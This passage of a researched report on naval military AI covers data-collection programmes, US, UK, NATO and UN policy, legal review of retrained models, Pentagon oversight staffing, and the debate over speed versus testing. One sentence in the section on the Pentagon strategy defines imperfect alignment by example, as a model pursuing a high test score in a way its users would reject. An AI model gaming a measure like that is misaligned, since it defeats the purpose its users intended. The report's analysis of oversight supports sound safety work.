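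An earlier prototype, the Data Edge Collection Kit, gathered thousands of hours of material for training. John Phelan, then Secretary of the Navy, said the kit turned ships into "learning systems, not static platforms" (DefenseScoop, *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development*, 2026). In the same article, Applied Intuition's Jason Brown compares the approach to that of driverless-car developers, who continually collect data and update the cars' software.

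The comparison works fairly well for avoiding collisions. A destroyer meets other vessels every day, and a sailor can often correct a wrong label within minutes by looking through binoculars or radioing the other ship. Labels should therefore be much easier to obtain than they are for mines. The comparison works less well for recognising hostile craft, because a ship may go months without meeting one.

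The selection of clips could repeat the problem of unchecked contacts. If software sends only the clips in which it detected a vessel, footage of a small boat it missed stays on the ship's hard drive. A button that let the lookout mark the moment and save the clip would help, but the lookout would have to know that reporting errors was part of the job. Applied Intuition (2026) advertised that the prototype's models would improve with "minimal sailor intervention". Minimal intervention is convenient for installing updates, but sailors are often the only people who can see what the cameras missed.

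Errors can also spread farther than before. A mistake in a paper log misleads mainly the people who read that log, but the new system creates digital records of the vessels it detects, which the Navy can share across the fleet and use to study vessels' habits. If a model repeatedly mistakes one kind of fishing boat for a patrol craft, the same error could enter the records of all five destroyers, and analysts might take the agreement between ships as confirmation. Each record should therefore include the model version that produced it and whether a person confirmed the classification.

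Applied Intuition says the same computers and sensors can later run other detection models as software updates. A destroyer could leave port with a navigation aid and, during the voyage, receive a model that labels vessels as threats. The crew would then have a new system whose errors would be far more serious, so the Navy should require a separate operational test and crew qualification before anyone switches it on.

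## What states require and what they do

No treaty deals specifically with AI in weapons. The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, but most of the detailed rules on testing models and training operators are policies that defence ministries wrote for themselves and can change. The table compares two national policies with two sets of international principles.

| | Does it bind? | Who should follow it | Operators' training | Testing and updates | Operators' role |
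|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, inside the Pentagon | US forces and agencies with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons | Required | Realistic tests, with retests after changes | Trained operators must be able to understand the display and switch functions off |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Yes, inside the Ministry of Defence, with exceptions | Everyone in the ministry who buys, develops or uses AI | Should include rare cases and falling back on other methods | Tests of old and new behaviour after an update | Users must take part in development and testing, including after retraining |
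| NATO principles (2021) | No | NATO and its members | Not covered directly | Testing throughout the lifecycle | People should be able to switch a system off |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | States that endorse it | Should cover the system's limits and reduce automation bias | Testing throughout the lifecycle, with checks on systems that keep learning | People should be able to switch a system off |

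None of the four sets a minimum accuracy for a model or a maximum share of its errors that operators may accept.

### The American directive and its overdue revision

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it leaves out much of the AI that navies use. It doesn't apply to an unarmed drone that only searches for mines, and it probably doesn't apply to Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't attack them. Senior Pentagon officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service. They don't have to review a system that defends a crewed ship against missiles under an operator's supervision, as Aegis does in automatic mode. This exemption suits a ship that has only seconds to respond, but defensive weapons can also kill friendly pilots.

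*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Navies would benefit most from a decision on whether software that recommends targets falls under the same rules as the weapons that hit them.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year as AI improves. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". Public sources do not show clearly whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. According to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and an analyst at Georgetown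 University was still attributing that phrase to the department in October.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not announce. The doctrine describes current practice as a human in the loop, with a person starting each action. It envisages future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and accepts that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The 2023 directive would not necessarily prevent such systems, because "appropriate" judgement need not mean that a person approves each attack.

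The doctrine warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. It also advises caution about depending too much on AI outputs without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well be true today, but the doctrine's chapter on the future describes something different.

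### Britain's more detailed rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) goes much further on operators. It covers recognition software and decision-support tools as well as weapons, so a British mine-hunting model would fall under it. Projects must identify the users, write requirements and acceptance tests for their needs, and involve them in development and testing. This duty continues after software updates and retraining. "Users" includes maintainers and people the system affects, as well as the sailor at the console.

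Several of the rules address problems that the shootdowns and experiments revealed. Where AI advises an operator, the project should identify other sources of the same information and where they come from. On Gettysburg, that would have meant sources other than IFF. Training should help operators match their trust to the conditions and include cases that force them to fall back on other methods. When AI supports important or risky decisions, an expert should check its output. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable limits, the ministry must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

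The ministry also says that the operator is not solely responsible for how an AI system behaves. Each project must name the people responsible for different parts of the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. Naming them is a sensible defence against the moral crumple zone, because an investigator could trace a wrong label to someone other than the sailor who accepted it.

But a weak project could still comply with the rules. It could, for example, involve two sailors for an afternoon and argue that it had involved users. The rules use "must" for involving users but only "should" for much of the training analysis, and a project that cannot meet a requirement may adapt the rule after assessing the extra risk. When the ministry issued the directive, it had no set competency profiles for AI jobs and had not yet published the second part, which was to contain detailed guidance.

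Senior commands must send the ministry a yearly statement of ethical assurance with evidence that auditors can check. The directive doesn't require the ministry to publish these statements, so outsiders cannot use them to judge whether the Royal Navy follows the rules.

### NATO's principles and the Political Declaration

NATO's members agreed six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the most relevant to a ship's crew, means that people can detect unintended behaviour and respond, for example by switching the system off. The principles are political commitments, and each member decides how to apply them.

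The UK Ministry of Defence says its principles are closely aligned with NATO's, and it supports a NATO board that is developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A shared standard would be useful at sea, where ships from several countries often sail in one group. A British commander who receives a contact from an allied ship needs to know whether a person confirmed it and how the ally tested the model. Under JSP 936, British officials must already make sure that foreign AI and data meet British policy before using them.

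The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, including Australia, Japan, South Korea and the UK, but not China, India or Russia. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand what a system can and cannot do, so that they can make informed judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias.

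Training the people who approve a system's use is valuable because a commander may never have seen the model fail. Experiments suggest that explaining a system's limits helps less than letting people experience its failures, yet a state could meet the declaration's wording with an hour-long slide presentation. The declaration has no inspectors or penalties, so its main effect is probably to give officials in each country something to cite when they request training money.

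### The UN talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a new rule. At the 2021 review conference, the United States, Russia, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). China was among the 40 countries calling for new law, but it wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, not their development.

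The next review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference settled on "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

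Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. In October, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. The assembly can pass a resolution by majority, so even overwhelming support there can leave the Geneva talks unchanged.

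Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and noted that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both reactions are fair. The experts had only ten days in 2022 to consider possible measures, so having two years to produce an instrument is progress, but the states that opposed binding rules can still refuse them in 2028.

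The experts can build on a working text whose 2025 versions provided for human judgement and control suited to the context, legal reviews, training for users, and limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration. The conference president expects it to become clear over the next two years which weapons the law already prohibits and which ones states may regulate.

The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. An anti-ship weapon targets a vessel, so it would probably be restricted rather than banned, even though the vessel has a crew. States would still have to decide whether a learned model counts as unpredictable. A model might be predictable in the strait where testers tried it but not in another, which suggests that the rule should apply to a weapon's use in particular conditions.

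Human Rights Watch has proposed a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the convention, like those campaigners achieved for antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. No single state could block it. However, the United States, Russia, China and India all stayed out of the landmine treaty, and if they stayed out of this one too, it would not cover several of the largest navies. It could still influence those four countries, because their allies might refuse to buy certain weapons or host them in port.

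### Legal review and retraining

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The UK, China, Australia, Japan and South Korea are parties to the protocol. The United States and India are not, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

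Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon. For example, a 1907 convention forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. They then ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether a crew can direct it at a military target and limit its effects as the law requires. For a weapon with a recognition model, the answer to the last question depends on test results, such as how often the model mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol craft.

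Article 36 does not mention retraining. The Red Cross's 2006 guide advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it after its first review, but engineers may change millions of parameters without noticeably altering what a model does. Reviewing every new version would also be slow. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told US lawyers to complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If engineers released a version every week, lawyers who took all ten days would still be reviewing one version when the next arrived.

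The same memo bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of a counter-drone weapon for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The same test could be used to decide when a retrained model needs another legal review. It would require one when retraining adds a new kind of target, when the navy wants to use the model in different waters, or when errors exceed the level accepted in the first review. Correcting a few labels for familiar craft would not normally require one.

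But small changes can add up. Suppose reviewers accept a model that mistakes 0.5% of fishing boats for minelaying craft, on condition that the rate stays below 1%. Each of the next six updates improves detection of minelaying craft but adds 0.2 percentage points to that rate. No single update looks important, but the third takes the rate to 1.1% and the sixth to 1.7%. Engineers therefore need to compare each version with the limits in the last legal review, not just with the previous version.

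A change in the crew can affect a legal review as much as a change in the model. If a later test finds that operators accept far more of the model's false alarms than reviewers assumed, the review is out of date even if the software hasn't changed. JSP 936 partly addresses this by requiring projects to analyse how they divide work between people and AI, partly to provide evidence for legal reviews, and to seek legal advice at the start and at relevant later stages. After an update, projects must test both existing and new behaviour, but the directive doesn't specify when retraining requires a new legal review.

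Few states publish their weapons reviews, so it is hard to know how often lawyers reject a weapon or whether any navy has repeated a review because engineers retrained the model.

### What navies do

The United States publishes more than most countries about its rules and its failures. It has the largest visible programme of naval AI, including fast updates for mine-recognition models, cameras on five destroyers and an order for 30 uncrewed vessels. Outsiders know about its accidents largely because journalists, auditors and Navy investigators reported them. A longer list of American failures is therefore poor evidence that other navies have fewer.

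British practice fits the British rules fairly well in at least one project, Intelligent Ship. Royal Navy officers tried successive versions of the system, and its designers changed later versions in response to the officers' difficulties. But the project began before the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936 and never used realistic data, so it doesn't show how the rules work on a system that is going to sea.

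The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* cites a French admiral responsible for NATO's digital work as saying that several NATO countries use AI to track tankers that evade sanctions on Russian oil. This tracking is easier to supervise than an attack because an analyst who doubts an identification can usually wait for another satellite picture.

Georgetown researchers have studied thousands of public procurement requests from China's armed forces. The Decoder reports that these include requests for AI to track ships and find targets at sea. The requests are useful evidence of what the Chinese military wants, but not of which systems reached its ships or how well they work. They are even weaker evidence of whether a Chinese officer may reject the software's advice, or what happens to one who does.

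At the UN talks in 2019, Australia described its approach as a system of control in nine stages. It starts with law and policy and continues through design, testing, training, limits on each mission and evaluation afterwards. This fits the lifecycle approach well because it does not rely on one operator to correct every earlier mistake. In 2025 the government ordered a fleet of Ghost Shark uncrewed submarines for A$1.7 billion. Control of a submarine that is out of contact depends mostly on the stages before launch, so the fleet will be a demanding test of the system.

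Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in 2025 for AI in the development of military equipment. Officials sort projects by risk and examine the riskier ones for compliance with law and policy, including whether people stay involved. Japan also has a practical reason to automate, because its new Mogami-class frigates, which can hunt mines with uncrewed vehicles, have crews of only about 90.

None of these countries publishes regular figures for how often its naval operators accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. Secrecy can justify withholding the accuracy of a particular sonar model, but it is a weaker reason for withholding how many operators requalified after an update or how many systems failed a test with ordinary crews.

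### Too few people to apply the policy

The Pentagon has had principles for AI since 2020. In 2021 it added six priorities, or tenets, including testing and real-time monitoring, and in 2022 it set out 64 tasks to put them into practice. According to GAO's October 2026 report on responsible AI, the Pentagon's central AI office writes guidance and offers training, while the armed services and agencies do most of the work on their own systems.

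*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was reorganising. As of April, 29 of the 64 pieces of work were still incomplete. A council meant to help the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

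The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February, or 126 for each of the division's three staff. With all ten posts filled, there would have been 38 for each. The staff don't have to review every project, because the services are responsible for their own projects, but the services also need expert advice. A navy team that wants help designing a test for a recognition model may have few people to ask.

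GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, so the gaps may close. Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a department-wide share from about 12% to 74%.

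The tenets are easier to neglect than a formal instruction. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memo. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

### Whether delay is the greater risk

The Department of War's AI strategy, set out in a January memo from Hegseth, treats military AI as a race and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). It does not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. For example, a model is imperfectly aligned if it pursues a high test score in a way its users would reject.

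The argument for this ranking is that waiting can also kill people. An enemy can introduce a new drone or mine within weeks, and a crew may die because a better model is still going through approval. The side that learns faster also gains more with each cycle. No model will be perfect, so a navy that waits for a perfect one will never field any. The strategy also supports part of what operators need, since it calls for giving them AI and collecting their feedback "within days not years".

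But some of the strategy's methods work against careful supervision. It lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's testing manual are department policies, so the board might be able to waive parts of them. The strategy also calls for deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time for a crew to learn how a new model fails, and the testing manual excluded generative AI in 2024.

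Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. Usage is a poor measure of success. When soldiers working on Maven noticed an algorithm performing badly, they switched it off, which was good judgement but would have lowered its usage figures.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology disputes that care and speed are opposites. He told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows whether a system works and teaches operators its limits. The Pentagon similarly argued in 2022 that responsible AI builds trust and so speeds up adoption. This is persuasive for a recognition model, since sailors who discover its faults in combat may stop using it. But care and speed still conflict to some extent, because a two-week test delays a useful update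 by two weeks.

Whether to accept that delay depends on the system. A test is worth the wait if

chance that the test finds a serious fault × harm the fault would cause > harm the update would prevent during the delay

Suppose an update would prevent three missed mines a week, so delaying it for a two-week test would mean six more misses. A fault in the update would cause 100 extra misses before anyone noticed it, but the test would find it. If one update in ten has such a fault, the test prevents ten misses on average and is worth the delay. If one in 50 does, the test prevents two on average, and the navy should release the update immediately. A general rule that ranks delay above error would therefore be wrong in one of these cases.

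By the same calculation, if the test took two days, the delay would do less harm than missing one mine, so testing would be worthwhile even for the more reliable updates. Faster testing requires qualified testers, recorded data and available crews. The Pentagon has instead cut its testing office and left most of its responsible-AI posts empty, which makes each test slower and strengthens the argument for skipping it.

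The risks of delay and error are harder to compare for attacks on ships or people. A late update may lead to the deaths of a friendly crew, while a wrong identification may kill civilians. A commander may legitimately accept a higher risk of losing a ship to reach a strait sooner, but the law does not allow the same freedom to put civilians at risk. The Decoder reports that the Navy repeated the Pentagon's ranking in its own strategy, although errors have very different consequences in mine clearance, navigation and attack.

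Congress could set limits that the waiver board cannot remove. Three Democratic senators wrote in September that recent events had made them more concerned that agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include safeguards in the 2027 defence bill. A law could require tests with representative crews before an AI system recommends or carries out attacks, and again after a material change to the system. It would also have to fund the people who run those tests.
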